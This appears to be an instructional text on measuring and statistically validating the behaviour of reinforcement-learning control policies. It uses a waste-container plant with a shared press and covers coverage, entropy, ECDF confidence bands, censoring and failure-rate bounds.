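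Reinforcement learning with PPO's method of limiting each update reduced both problems. The smallest model's coverage fell at first but had risen by 12 percentage points after 30,000 updates. The share of presses on the most frequent button dropped from 70 to 35 per cent when the history contained no more than ten repetitions, but stayed high when it contained many. Adding a reward of 1 during training for each untried button the model pressed raised coverage further, from 50 to 70 per cent. Making the model try every button once at the start was the simplest change and the most effective. The largest model then played almost as well as the standard formula, which suggests that its weakness was in exploring rather than comparing known payoffs.

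These models are much smaller than the leading ones of late 2026. Schmied and colleagues expected larger models to behave similarly but didn't test any. They also note that 50 presses are too few for 20 buttons. The percentages therefore describe only these models on this task, but researchers can apply the coverage measure to any policy with a fixed list of actions.

### Action entropy

Coverage counts an action that a policy took once in the same way as one it took a thousand times. *Action entropy* also takes the frequencies into account. If $p(a)$ is the share of decisions in which the policy took action $a$, the entropy in bits is

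$$H=-\sum_a p(a)\log_2 p(a).$$

The entropy of a policy's action frequencies is 0 if the policy always takes the same action and highest if it takes all actions equally often. If the policy chooses among six bitrates, the maximum is $\log_2 6\approx 2.58$ bits. A policy that never uses two of the six can reach at most 2 bits, so an unexpectedly low entropy can be a first sign that the policy neglects some actions.

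You can't tell from the entropy which actions are missing, or whether any are. A policy that uses four of the six bitrates equally often has an entropy of 2 bits. A policy that uses all six, choosing one 56 per cent of the time and the others about 9 per cent each, has almost the same entropy. Higher entropy isn't always better either. On the steady 3000 kbps link, the best policy always picks 2850 and has an entropy of 0, while a policy that switches between 1850 and 4300 to reach the same average has an entropy of 0.98 bits.

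Entropy can reveal neglected actions in a policy that is sure of each decision, but only if we average the action probabilities over all states before computing it. Dereventsov and colleagues call this *batch-entropy* and distinguish it from the entropy of the policy's choice in each state, averaged over states. A perfect digit reader is certain about every image, so its average entropy is 0. If all ten digits are equally common, its batch-entropy is 3.32 bits, because it uses every label equally often. The batch-entropy of a reader that never used the labels 2, 7 and 8 could not exceed 2.81 bits.

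Both versions ignore the order of actions. Arigbabu (2026), in *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior*, computed entropy for made-up records of language-model agents. One agent always followed the same two steps, so the entropy of its whole action sequences was 0, but its action entropy was 1 bit because each step made up half of its actions. Arigbabu treats entropy as a description rather than a score, because a low value can mean focus or rigidity and a high value can mean useful exploration or indecision. A sudden change in entropy is a reason to check in the records which actions have become more or less common.

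## How can one tell that a policy overloads a shared resource?

A policy can aim at the right volume for every container and still bring the plant to a stop, because the containers share a press. The fault is in when the containers become ready relative to each other, so we have to look at several containers and the press together.

### Two containers, one press

In this constructed example, containers X and Y start empty and each gain 1 unit per 60-second step, without noise. Both have their best optimal volume at 30 units and a lower one at 20. Each product uses 10 units. The only press takes 120 seconds to start and 180 seconds per product, so a load of 30 units keeps it busy for 660 seconds. The policy empties a container once it holds 30 units and the press is free.

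| Step | X | Y | Press time left | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 s | wait | 0 |
| 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 s | empty X | 1 |
| 31 | 0 | 31 | 660 s | wait | 0 |
| 35 | 4 | 35 | 420 s | wait | 0 |
| 39 | 8 | 39 | 180 s | wait | −1 |
| 40 | 9 | 40 | 120 s | (overflow) | |

Y overflows two minutes before the press is free, and after step 30 no action could have prevented it. Emptying Y at step 20 would have prevented the overflow. That earns only 1/3, but the press is free again at step 29, in time for X. Y is next ready at step 51. X then has to wait for the press once, for two steps, and from then on the policy can empty both containers at exactly 30 for as long as the inflow stays steady.

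With random inflow, X and Y would become ready together only in some episodes. In the others, the policy would empty both at about 30. An episode like the one above adds one emptying of X at 30 and none of Y, so both ECDFs rise steeply at 30, as a perfect policy's would. With a slightly faster press, Y might last until the policy could empty it at 38. Y's ECDF would then have a tail on the right, even though the problem began when the policy emptied X.

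The same fault can occur without learning. *Price-Optimized EV and Heat-Pump Scheduling Can Exceed Uncoordinated Feeder Peaks* (Hein, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) simulated a rural German power network in which 30 per cent of connections had an electric car and 30 per cent a heat pump. When each device followed its own cheapest schedule, they all drew power in the same cheap hours and loaded the shared transformer to 253 per cent of its capacity in a winter week. With no optimisation and random evening start times for the cars, the peak was 78.5 per cent. Each schedule was optimal for its own device, so checking the devices one by one would not have revealed the overload.

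Hein and colleagues also added a grid fee that was lower at night. The weekly peak occurred during the low-fee hours in 99 of 104 weeks, compared with 53 without the fee, but it was still at least 89.8 per cent as high. An incentive that affects every device the same way mostly moves the peak to another hour. Emptying Y at 20 and X at 30 works because it treats the two containers differently.

### Four measures

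The remaining press time, which the bottom panel of a trajectory plot shows, becomes informative when we compare it with the time a container has left. If container $i$ holds $v_i$ units and gains $\alpha_i$ per step of $\delta$ seconds, and the press needs another $p$ seconds, its expected slack is

$$\text{slack}_i=\delta\,\frac{40-v_i}{\alpha_i}-p.$$

At step 31, Y's slack is $60\cdot 9-660=-120$ seconds. A negative value means the container will probably overflow before the press is free. With several presses, $p$ refers to the one that will be free first among those that can take the material. In the plant that Pendyala and colleagues studied in 2024, some containers could use only one of the two presses, so a free press didn't help all of them.

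Blocked requests are the easiest sign of an overload to count, but a count of zero doesn't rule one out. The policy in the example makes no blocked requests because it waits while the press is busy. A high count isn't always dangerous, because the containers concerned may still have plenty of room.

We can also count *collision steps*, the time steps the plant spends in a collision. *Curriculum RL meets Monte Carlo Planning* is not quite consistent about what counts as a collision. Its description of the plant requires "one or more containers" near or above their best volume while the press is busy with another, but its list of metrics requires at least two. X and Y spend nine steps in a collision by the first rule but none by the second, because X is already empty when the press starts. Under both rules, someone has to decide how close to the best volume counts as "near", so counts from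 different studies may not be comparable.

Idle time helps to separate bad timing from a lack of capacity. In the example, the press stood idle for 30 steps before the policy first used it, so there was time to empty Y. To see whether a plant has enough capacity on average, we can add up the share of press time that each container needs if the policy always empties it at volume $v_i$:

$$U=\sum_i\frac{\alpha_i\,g_i(v_i)}{\delta\,v_i}.$$

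Here $g_i(v_i)$ is the time the press needs for the load. For X and Y, $U$ is 0.73 when the policy empties both at 30. A third container of the same kind would raise $U$ to 1.1, and then no policy could keep up. Emptying X and Y at 20 gives 0.8, because the press has to start more often. Early emptying therefore uses some of the capacity it is meant to protect, which matters much more in a full plant than in a quiet one.

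Idle time needs to be measured separately for each machine. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* examined Park, a learned policy that distributes computing jobs among servers, and found that it repeatedly sent small jobs to slow servers while fast ones stood idle. The average idle time across all servers could still have looked normal.

Short queues don't prove that a policy shares a resource well. In *Prospective Action-Resource Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Electric HGV Fleets*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained policies for 20 electric lorries that share charging stations between Folkestone and Glasgow. The learned policy with the shortest queues finished the journey 17 minutes later than the researchers' own method and cost £158 more per lorry. The researchers therefore interpret queue time together with completion time and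 cost.

Xu and colleagues drew a heatmap of the pressure on the chargers because the route has 32 charging stations, too many to plot as separate lines. The heatmap showed a bottleneck at one station's slow chargers during the drivers' long rest. The bottleneck appeared under several methods, including a handwritten rule and a conventional optimiser, which suggests that the route and the rest rules contribute to it. But its severity differed between methods, so the policy matters too.

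### No policy looked ahead

Pendyala and colleagues concluded from the 2023 experiments with two presses that the policies had learned reasonable behaviour only for containers "operated in isolation". None of the policies accounted for all presses being busy when a container reached its best volume, and none emptied another container early to keep a press free.

The handwritten controller in the 2024 study didn't account for competition for the presses either. Its emergency rule, which empties a container at 37 units, would not have saved Y, because at step 37 the press still needs 300 seconds and Y has only three steps left. Pendyala and colleagues proposed emptying some containers earlier as the remedy and left it to later work.

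### A program that predicts collisions

*Curriculum RL meets Monte Carlo Planning* (2025) studied this problem in plants with 7 to 12 containers and a single press. For each plant, the researchers trained 15 policies from different seeds with the three-phase reward and tested each one in five episodes of 600 one-minute steps.

To build the program that predicts collisions, the researchers simulated pairs of containers filling at random, with two million repetitions for a plant. They recorded when both containers were near their best volumes while the press was busy, then trained a classifier made of many small decision trees to estimate the probability of a collision. The classifier's inputs are the two volumes, their distances from the best volumes, and the average and variability of both fill rates.

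During a test episode, the policy chooses first. If it chooses to empty a container, the plant does so. If it chooses to do nothing, the program calculates the risk for every pair. When the highest risk among containers that are already fairly full passes a threshold, the program empties the container with that risk. The program can therefore add emptyings but never delay one. In the example, it would have to act before step 30, because the policy chooses to empty X at that step.

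The table shows the policy with the fewest collision steps in each group of 15, without and with the program. The ratio compares emptyings at the better optimal volume with emptyings at the lower one.

| Containers | Collision steps | Ratio of high to low | Actions per container |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 72.4 → 22.0 | 45.7 → 1.0 | 20.0 → 25.6 |
| 8 | 77.2 → 66.2 | 8.4 → 2.2 | 18.9 → 20.8 |
| 9 | 117.0 → 89.8 | 16.5 → 4.5 | 19.4 → 21.2 |
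| 10 | 154.6 → 138.2 | 30.5 → 3.3 | 18.9 → 20.8 |
| 11 | 130.8 → 83.2 | 3.1 → 1.8 | 20.6 → 22.5 |
| 12 | 126.4 → 117.4 | 1.9 → 1.6 | 23.1 → 23.2 |

With seven containers, the time spent in collisions fell from 12 to 4 per cent of the episode. The difference is about 50 steps with a standard error of about 9, so chance in the test episodes is unlikely to explain it. With 12 containers, the difference is 9 steps with a standard error of about 19, which is no evidence of an improvement. Choosing the policies by their collision steps makes all these figures look better than they should, but the median policies followed a similar pattern, with collision steps falling from 81.6 to 34.4 with seven containers and from 195.8 to 175.6 with 12.

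The program also reduced the share of emptyings that took place more than 5 units above the better optimum in every plant, and the press processed about as much material as before or more. The researchers think the result with 12 containers was weak because the press was hardly ever idle. They suggest that collision checks work well for up to about 11 containers per press and that a larger plant may need another press.

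Looking at containers in pairs may be another reason. Suppose X, Y and a similar container Z reach 30 units at steps 30, 35 and 40. Any two of them can share the press, because the one that waits holds at most 37 units when its turn comes. With all three, the press is free at step 42 and next at step 54. Y reaches capacity at step 45 and Z at step 50, so whichever of them has to wait until step 54 overflows. Seven containers form 35 groups of three, and 12 form 220.

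Without the program, there were fewer collision steps with 12 containers than with 10, although more containers were competing for the press. One possible explanation, based on the ratios, is that the policy for 12 containers already made about a third of its emptyings at the lower optimum. Overflows could also lower the count, because an episode that ends early has less time for collisions. Dividing the collision steps by the length of the episode is therefore safer than comparing raw counts.

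### When the repair looks like the fault

With seven containers, the ratio of 1.0 means that about half of the emptyings happen at the lower optimum, where almost none happened before. Someone who saw only the ECDFs with and without the program would probably conclude that the policy had started to empty too early. Its ratio and number of actions moved towards those of plain PPO, which really did empty too early.

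The rise in actions per container adds little information beyond the ratio. If typical values for the two optima are 27 and 14 units, and every action emptied a container at one of them, the policy removed about 534 units per container without the program and about 525 with it. The program made the policy remove roughly the same amount of material in smaller loads, and both the ratio and the number of actions reflect that change.

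To tell whether a policy empties a container early as a precaution or just prematurely, we have to know what the rest of the plant was doing each time. The drop in collision steps isn't enough, because a policy that always empties at the lower optimum seldom lets a container get near its best volume, so it would also have few collisions. The reward in the last training phase doesn't distinguish the two cases either, because it is the same for both optima.

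### Separating precaution from premature emptying

For each early emptying, we need to know whether the press would have been free later, when the container reached its best volume. We can't read this directly from the log, because the early emptying changed what the press did next. Sorting the early emptyings by whether the press was busy at the time doesn't help, because a container can only be emptied when a press is free.

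We can estimate it from the other containers. Container $i$ will be ready in about

$$k_i=\frac{v_i^{*}-v_i}{\alpha_i}$$

steps, where $v_i^{*}$ is its best volume. It has a *rival* if another container will be ready at nearly the same time, so that the press could not finish one load before the other container is ready. At step 20 in the example, X and Y will both be ready in 10 steps, and a load takes 11 minutes, so they are rivals.

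We then draw two ECDFs for each container, one for emptyings with a rival and one for emptyings without. The following constructed figures show two policies that each make half their emptyings at the lower optimum, as in the plant with seven containers.

| Policy | Early with a rival | Early without a rival | Early overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precautionary | 48 of 60 | 2 of 40 | 50 of 100 |
| Premature | 30 of 60 | 20 of 40 | 50 of 100 |

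The two policies have identical ordinary ECDFs. When we split each ECDF by whether there were rivals, only the precautionary policy's two curves differ. The curve without rivals is more useful, because competition can't justify an early emptying there. It serves the same purpose as the control test with a press for every container, but it applies to the policy that the plant would use.

The split can leave few emptyings to compare, because each policy creates its own situations, and one that empties everything early may rarely have two fairly full containers. We can avoid this by choosing the states ourselves and recording the policy's decisions. For this test, we can keep X at 20 units with the press free and vary the volume in Y. A precautionary policy should often empty X when Y also holds about 20 units and seldom when Y is nearly empty. If it empties X regardless of Y, it isn't responding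 to the competition for the press. The chosen states should resemble ones from real episodes, since we learn little from a network's response to a state it would never encounter.

Even a dependence on Y doesn't show that the early emptying was worthwhile. To check, we can restart the simulator from the saved state, make the policy wait, and repeat the run many times with different random inflows. One run isn't enough, because good precautions often turn out to have been unnecessary. Suppose an overflow brings a penalty of 1 and loses 20 in rewards that the policy could otherwise have collected. Emptying 20 units early earns 1/3, while the same material would earn 2/3 as part of a load of 30. The precaution gives up 1/3, so it is worthwhile if waiting carries a risk of overflow above 1.6 per cent. At a risk of 5 per cent, emptying early would clearly be right, even though waiting would cause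 no overflow 19 times out of 20.

The result also depends on which policy makes the decisions after the wait. If the same policy continues and handles the competition badly, waiting will look worse than it needed to be. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* deals with a similar problem by running several handwritten rules under the same conditions as the learned policy and comparing it with the best of them, so a situation in which every rule fails doesn't count as the policy's mistake. In the plant, we could let several rules take over after the wait. If one of them regularly brings the container to its best volume without harming the other containers, the early emptying was avoidable.

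The 2025 results are consistent with both explanations. Among emptyings at one of the two optima, the share at the lower one with the program was 50 per cent for seven containers, 18 per cent for nine and 38 per cent for 12. If early emptyings depended only on competition for the press, the plant with seven containers should have had the smallest share. The researchers chose the program's threshold separately for each plant, so it may have intervened more readily in the plant with seven. That could still be sensible, since an extra start does little harm when the press is often idle. Splitting the emptyings by whether another container was competing for the press would show how many were precautions.

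## How far can the curves be trusted?

Splitting a container's emptyings by whether it had a rival leaves fewer of them for each curve. Because the inflow is random, a curve based on a few emptyings can look quite different from one based on thousands. We need to know how much of a rise at 20 units could be due to chance before we conclude from it that a policy acts too early.

### A band around the curve

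Suppose the $n$ emptyings behind an ECDF are independent of each other, and let $F$ be the curve the policy would produce in the long run. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality limits the distance between the two. With a probability of at least $1-\alpha$, they are nowhere further apart than

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2n}}.$$

We draw one line $\varepsilon$ above the ECDF and another $\varepsilon$ below it to get a confidence band. For 95 per cent confidence, $\alpha$ is 0.05.

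| Independent emptyings | Half-width of the band |
|---|---|
| 15 | 0.35 |
| 30 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.14 |
| 738 | 0.05 |

Policy B's curve rises to 0.55 at 25 units, but that value comes from only 11 emptyings, which gives a half-width of 0.41. Even if those emptyings were independent, the long-run share could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.95.

*The Statistical Compass* (2026) distinguishes a band that covers the whole curve at once from a collection of intervals for single points. Because ours covers the whole curve, we can look at the curve first and then pick out the volume that seems suspicious. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means*, added the band to a simulation tool called MODES and used it to bound other quantities, such as quantiles. With 30 emptyings, for example, the long-run median lies between the volumes where the ECDF passes 0.25 and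 0.75. To bound the volumes where the curve passes 0.1 and 0.9, which measure a policy's consistency, we need a half-width below 0.1, which takes at least 185 emptyings.

Each of the eleven containers needs its own band. If each band has a 5 per cent chance of missing the container's long-run curve, the chance that at least one misses can be as high as 55 per cent. Dividing $\alpha$ by 11 lowers that maximum to 5 per cent, but it widens the band for 30 emptyings from 0.25 to 0.32.

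The DKW band is equally wide everywhere. *Inference for quantile-parametrized families via CDF confidence bands* (2025) describes alternatives that can be much narrower at both ends of the curve. These are better for studying very early or very late emptyings at a plant.

### Emptyings from one episode are not independent

Each emptying occupies a press, which can delay the next container and change when the two will again need a press at the same time. The starting volumes also influence which containers delay each other for much of the episode. Emptyings from the same episode therefore tend to be similar.

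Suppose the policy empties a slow container twice in each of 15 test episodes. In ten episodes it empties the container at 30 both times, and in the other five at 20 both times, so one third of the emptyings are at 20. If we treat the 30 emptyings as independent, the standard error of that share is 0.086. But the second emptying in each episode only repeats the first, so we have 15 independent observations and the standard error is 0.122.

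In less extreme cases, a rough guide is the effective number of observations,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho},$$

where $m$ is the number of emptyings per episode and $\rho$ is the correlation between two emptyings from the same episode. A fast container with 20 emptyings in each of 15 episodes has 300 in total. With a correlation of only 0.2, they are worth about 62 independent ones, and the half-width grows from 0.08 to 0.17.

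We can avoid estimating $\rho$ by resampling whole episodes, a form of the method known as the bootstrap:

1. Draw 15 episodes at random from the 15 test episodes, putting each one back after drawing it. Some will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Pool the container's emptyings from the drawn episodes and compute their ECDF.
3. Record the largest vertical gap between this curve and the original one.
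4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The gap that 95 per cent of the repetitions stay below is the half-width of the band.

Hao, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Bootstrapping Fitted Q-Evaluation for Off-Policy Inference*, tested how much it matters whether a bootstrap resamples whole episodes or single steps. They estimated a policy's expected reward from recorded episodes of a small task called Cliff Walking, then compared the true distribution of the estimation error with the one each bootstrap produced. Resampling whole episodes reproduced the true distribution closely, while resampling single steps gave an irregular and wrong one.

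The same rule applies to tests of language models, where several answers to one prompt resemble each other. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) resamples "the cluster and never the row". For one set of results, the study had only the overall rate from 670 answers to 52 prompts, so it calculated the uncertainty as if there had been 52 observations. A plant study that kept only pooled emptyings could likewise set $n$ to the number of episodes.

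The bootstrap can't make up for a lack of episodes. *Curriculum RL meets Monte Carlo Planning* tested each policy in only five episodes, which give at most 126 different resamples, however many are drawn. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) obtained narrow intervals from five groups of data and warns that such intervals are not evidence of a large effective sample.

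In a simulator, it is easier to run more episodes. Running 738 episodes of 600 steps takes about 443,000 steps, less than a quarter of the shortest training run in the 2023 plant study. If we then pick one emptying at random from each episode, we have 738 independent values and a half-width of 0.05. (This gives every episode equal weight, whereas the pooled curve gives more weight to episodes with many emptyings.)

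### Comparing two policies

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares two ECDFs by their largest vertical distance, $D$. If the two samples contain $n$ and $m$ independent emptyings, the difference is significant at the 5 per cent level when $D$ exceeds roughly

$$1.36\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{m}}.$$

This threshold is 0.35 for 30 emptyings from each policy and 0.50 for 15. Standard software uses the number of emptyings as the sample size, so it will report too many differences when the emptyings are correlated. To correct for this, we can pool the episodes of both policies, split them at random into two new groups while keeping all emptyings from an episode together, and compute $D$ again. After many repetitions, the p-value is the share of random splits with a $D$ at least as large as the observed one.

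Some differences are large enough to remain significant after any such correction. In 2023, one PPO policy made more than 90 per cent of its emptyings of container C1-60 near the container's third-best optimal volume. If another policy made fewer than 40 per cent of its emptyings at or below that volume, $D$ would exceed 0.5, and the difference would be significant even if each of 15 episodes counted as a single observation.

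A significant result shows only that two policies behave differently, not which is better, and with enough episodes even a trivial difference becomes significant. The test is also poor at detecting differences in the rare cases that cause accidents. If 2 per cent of one policy's emptyings are dangerously late and none of the other's are, this adds only 0.02 to the distance between the curves. And if each policy comes from a single training run, the result doesn't show which training method is better.

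### Fillings that the episode cuts off

A container that is still filling when the episode ends adds no data point to the ECDF. Long fillings are more likely to be cut off than short ones, so the curve overstates the share of early emptyings.

Suppose a container starts empty and gains 0.1 units per step, and a policy empties it at 20 or 30 units with equal probability. An episode of 600 steps has on average 1.125 emptyings at 20 units and 1.0 at 30, so 53 per cent of the recorded emptyings are at 20 units, rather than 50 per cent. If an overflow elsewhere ends the episode after 250 steps, every recorded emptying is at 20 units.

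The Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical researchers use for patients who leave a study early, corrects for this. It uses the fact that an unfinished filling at 25 units has already passed 10 and 20 without being emptied. At each volume $v_k$ where an emptying occurred, let $n_k$ be the number of fillings that reached this volume under observation and $d_k$ the number that ended there in an emptying. The corrected curve is

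$$\hat F(v)=1-\prod_{v_k\le v}\left(1-\frac{d_k}{n_k}\right).$$

In an example with four fillings, the policy emptied the container at 10, 20 and 30 units, and the episode ended when the fourth filling had reached 25 units.

| Volume | Fillings that reached it | Emptyings there | Share that continued | Corrected curve | Uncorrected curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
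| 20 | 3 | 1 | 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 30 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Without the correction, two thirds of the emptyings appear to happen at or below 20 units. The corrected share is one half.

Episodes that start with partly full containers create the opposite bias, because a container that starts at 25 units can't be emptied at 20. We can correct for this too by counting the first filling in $n_k$ only from its starting volume upwards.

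The estimator assumes that an unfinished filling would have continued like the others that reached the same volume. This would be safe if volume rose at a fixed rate, but filling is noisy, and the episode ends at a fixed time rather than a fixed volume. *A Tutorial on Net Benefit Regression for Real-World Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* describes the same difficulty with medical costs. A healthier patient accumulates costs more slowly, and so has lower costs both on leaving the study and at death. The cost at which observation stopped is therefore correlated with the final cost, and the estimator doesn't allow for this.

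In the plant, this matters most for a policy that empties at regular intervals. Under such a policy, a filling with weak inflow has a low volume both when the episode ends and when the policy would have emptied it. The error is probably small if the noise is small, as in the earlier example, where volumes after 300 steps varied by only about 0.9 units.

A simpler remedy in a simulator is to keep running past step 600 until every filling that began before then has ended, and to leave out any that began later. No fillings are then cut off except those that overflow.

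### Overflow is an outcome of its own

When a container overflows, we also have a filling without an emptying, but we know how that filling ended. If we record it as cut off, we estimate the curve as if the policy would have emptied the container later.

Ranstam and Robertsson (2010), in *Statistical analysis of arthroplasty register data*, show how misleading this can be, using an example of five patients who each have an artificial hip. Three need another operation and two die before they need one. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of the risk of another operation is 100 per cent, although only 60 per cent have one. Death is a *competing* outcome, because it rules out the operation. The cumulative incidence estimator corrects the problem and gives each outcome its own curve. In the plant, the shares of fillings that ended in an emptying, ended in an overflow or are still in progress then always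 add up to 1.

The choice of estimator can change the whole curve for waiting times, but for volumes it matters mainly at the top, because an overflow happens at 40 units, above any normal emptying. If one filling in ten overflows, the curve for emptyings should end at 0.9, but an ordinary ECDF leaves out the overflow and ends at 1.

An overflow also cuts off the fillings in all the other containers, and this is harder to correct. Overflows tend to happen when the presses are overloaded, which is when the other containers would have had to wait unusually long to be emptied, so even the corrected curves will show too few late emptyings. In the 2023 DQN episodes that all ended this way, each overflow left ten other containers without a final emptying. The plot should therefore give the episode lengths as well as the number of overflows.

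### How rare disasters vanish

A small share of dangerous actions is easy to miss in an ECDF, as the 2024 study shows. The staged policy exceeded the limit of 40 units in 1.7 per cent of its actions, against 27.11 per cent for plain PPO. Yet Pendyala and colleagues concluded from the ECDFs for the slow-filling containers that the staged policy "consistently avoids reaching the critical volume threshold". The violations may have occurred in the faster-filling ones.

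The staged policy's 1.7 per cent share may mean that it exceeded the limit about once every ten hours of plant time. This assumes that its 56 emptyings are the number per episode and that the percentage refers to emptyings. A share this small is hard to see in the plot, because in a panel five centimetres high it takes up less than a millimetre, in the top right corner where the curve runs into the frame.

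Plotting the share *above* each volume on a logarithmic axis makes such events visible, because 1.7 per cent is then as far below 17 per cent as 10 per cent is below 100. We can also draw an ECDF of the highest volume in each episode. If the staged policy's violations were scattered at random, with one per episode on average, about 60 per cent of episodes would contain at least one. Violations would then account for more than half of the new curve's height, instead of a tiny step at the end of the ordinary curve. The new curve has one value per episode, so the DKW band applies to it without correction for dependence.

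None of this helps if the disaster didn't happen during the test. Resampling doesn't help either, since every resample contains only episodes in which nothing went wrong.

### The best of 15 seeds

Even a precise curve describes only the policy that produced it. The ECDFs in the 2023 and 2024 studies come from the best of 15 policies, and the others may behave quite differently. In the 2023 study by Pendyala and colleagues, with 11 containers, two presses and 120-second steps, the best DQN policy scored 72.19 and the median one 24.07. PPO's best policy scored 54.30 and its median one 49.58. DQN therefore had the better top policy, even though PPO's median score was more than twice as high.

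Luck in the test episodes can't explain the gap between DQN's best policy and its average one. The best policy's score varied between episodes with a standard deviation of 16.2, so its mean over 15 episodes has a standard error of about 4. If 15 policies were equally good, with this much noise we would expect the best to score about 1.7 standard errors, or 7 points, above the average. The actual gap is 48 points, so the policies differed in quality.

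The results are less clear in *Curriculum RL meets Monte Carlo Planning*, where the best policy is the one with the fewest collision steps. With seven containers and no collision program, the best policy had 72.4 collision steps and the median policy had 81.6. The standard deviation was about 20 over five episodes, so the standard error of each policy's average is about 9. If 15 policies were equally good, we would expect the luckiest to come out about 16 steps below the average. The observed gap was only 9 steps, so the "best" policy may be no better than the median. With 12 containers the gap was 69 steps, which is too large for luck alone.

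Which policy's curves to show depends on what the reader wants to know. An operator who trains 15 policies and installs the best one needs that policy's curves, measured on test episodes that weren't used to choose it. Someone who wants to know what a training method usually produces should also look at the median policy, and preferably at all 15.

### Bounding the probability of failure

If we count each test episode as a success or a failure, we can calculate how high the true failure rate might still be. The Clopper–Pearson method looks for the highest failure rate at which so few failures would still be reasonably likely. With no failures in $N$ independent episodes, the upper bound is

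$$p_{\max}=1-\alpha^{1/N}.$$

| Episodes without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate (95 per cent confidence) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45 per cent |
| 15 | 18 per cent |
| 45 | 6.4 per cent |
| 2,995 | 0.1 per cent |

The handwritten controller in the 2024 study had no violations in 15 episodes. On that evidence alone, it could still exceed the limit in up to 18 per cent of episodes.

In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) built an acceptance test on this method for policies whose inner workings the buyer can't inspect. An episode fails if the policy doesn't complete the task or exceeds a safety limit, so a policy can't appear safe by ending its episodes early. To show with 90 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most 5 per cent, a tester needs 45 episodes with no failures, 77 with one, or 306 with ten.

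They tried this on simulated robots, with 10,000 episodes for each policy and setting. In one task, a TRPO policy left only 1.5 per cent of its episodes unfinished but broke the safety limit in 99.8 per cent. A version trained with penalties for unsafe behaviour passed, with an overall failure rate of 0.8 per cent and an upper bound of 1.0 per cent.

The bound on average reward was far less useful. In another task, the version with safety penalties had a mean reward of 21.7, but the bound guaranteed only a mean of at least −278. This bound depends on the range of possible rewards, and the figures imply an assumed range of about 20,000. Counting failures avoids this problem because each episode contributes either 0 or 1.

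These guarantees hold only under the conditions of the test. In that second task, the policy's failure rate rose from 2.9 to 38.9 per cent when GS and colleagues added moderate noise to its observations. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows for some variation by testing a policy on several randomly drawn tasks and bounding its performance on an unseen one. In the plant, each task could be a day with its own fill rates, as long as future days come from the same distribution.

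The policy also has to be fixed before the test. *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026) draws its test episodes independently of both training and model selection, so the episodes used to choose the best of 15 seeds can't also be used to certify the chosen policy.

The number of episodes has to be fixed in advance too, at least for the Clopper–Pearson bound. GS and colleagues suggest saving effort by adding episodes only while a pass still looks possible, but this weakens the guarantee. A policy that fails in exactly 5 per cent of episodes has a 10 per cent chance of getting through 45 episodes without a failure. If the tester also accepts one failure after 77 episodes or two after 105, the policy's chance of passing at one of the three checks rises to about 18 per cent.

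*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) solves this with a bound that stays valid however often the tester checks it. The tester runs episodes in batches and recalculates the bound after each batch. The policy goes into service once the bound falls below the permitted level, and the test stops without approval if the budget runs out first. The probability of approving an unsafe policy in a given test stays below a limit set beforehand, even though the data determine when the test ends.

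## What can these plots not show?

Running more episodes makes a curve more precise, but it doesn't show why the policy makes a decision. For example, a plot might show that a policy empties container X early whenever container Y is fairly full. We still wouldn't know whether it did so because of Y's volume or because of something else that usually happens at the same time.

### What is the policy responding to?

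To find out why an agent acts as it does, researchers need to deliberately change its situation, as Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues argued in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021). In one of their six examples, a policy walks through a T-shaped maze to a reward at one of its two ends. In ordinary episodes, the reward is always on one side when the floor is grass and on the other when it is sand. The researchers trained one policy only on these episodes and another on all four combinations of floor type and reward side.

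| What the researchers do | What they measure | Trained on matching mazes | Trained on all mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch ordinary episodes | Policy goes to the reward | 99 per cent | almost 100 per cent |
| Place the reward at random | Policy goes to the reward | about 50 per cent | almost 100 per cent |
| Choose the floor at random | Policy goes to the side that normally matches the floor | 99 per cent | about 50 per cent |

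In ordinary episodes the two policies look alike. The experiments show that one follows the floor and the other follows the reward.

The mathematics explains why watching wasn't enough. When the reward is on the left, the probability that the policy goes left is

$$P(\text{left}\mid R=\text{left})=\sum_{f}P(\text{left}\mid f,\,R=\text{left})\,P(f\mid R=\text{left}),$$

where $f$ is the type of floor. In ordinary episodes, one floor has a probability of 1 and the other a probability of 0. If the researchers place the reward themselves, it no longer depends on the floor, so $P(f)$ replaces $P(f\mid R=\text{left})$ and each floor has a probability of one half. A policy that follows the floor then goes left about half the time. The new sum includes mazes in which floor and reward don't match. These never occur in ordinary episodes, so no number of such episodes can tell us what the policy would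 do there.

The argument is weaker when the two factors sometimes vary separately. Random inflow in the plant will occasionally fill Y while the other containers are low, and a large enough set of episodes will include some of these moments. The difficulty remains when the volumes nearly always rise together.

### Changing one container

Splitting early emptyings by whether the container had a rival is still observation, whereas holding X at 20 units and varying Y is an experiment. Varying a third container as well shows whether the policy responds to Y itself. In this constructed example, X and Y share a press, while Z uses a different one but usually fills along with Y. Two policies empty X early when Y and Z each hold about 20 units. We save a state in which X, Y and Z all hold 20 units and both presses are free, then change one volume at a time.

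| Volume in Y | Volume in Z | Policy D | Policy E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | empty X | empty X |
| 2 | 20 | wait | empty X |
| 20 | 2 | empty X | wait |

Policy D responds to Y, which competes with X for the press, while Policy E responds to Z, which doesn't. Their plots will look nearly the same as long as Y and Z fill together. If the mix of waste changes and Z starts to fill faster, Policy E will empty X at the wrong times.

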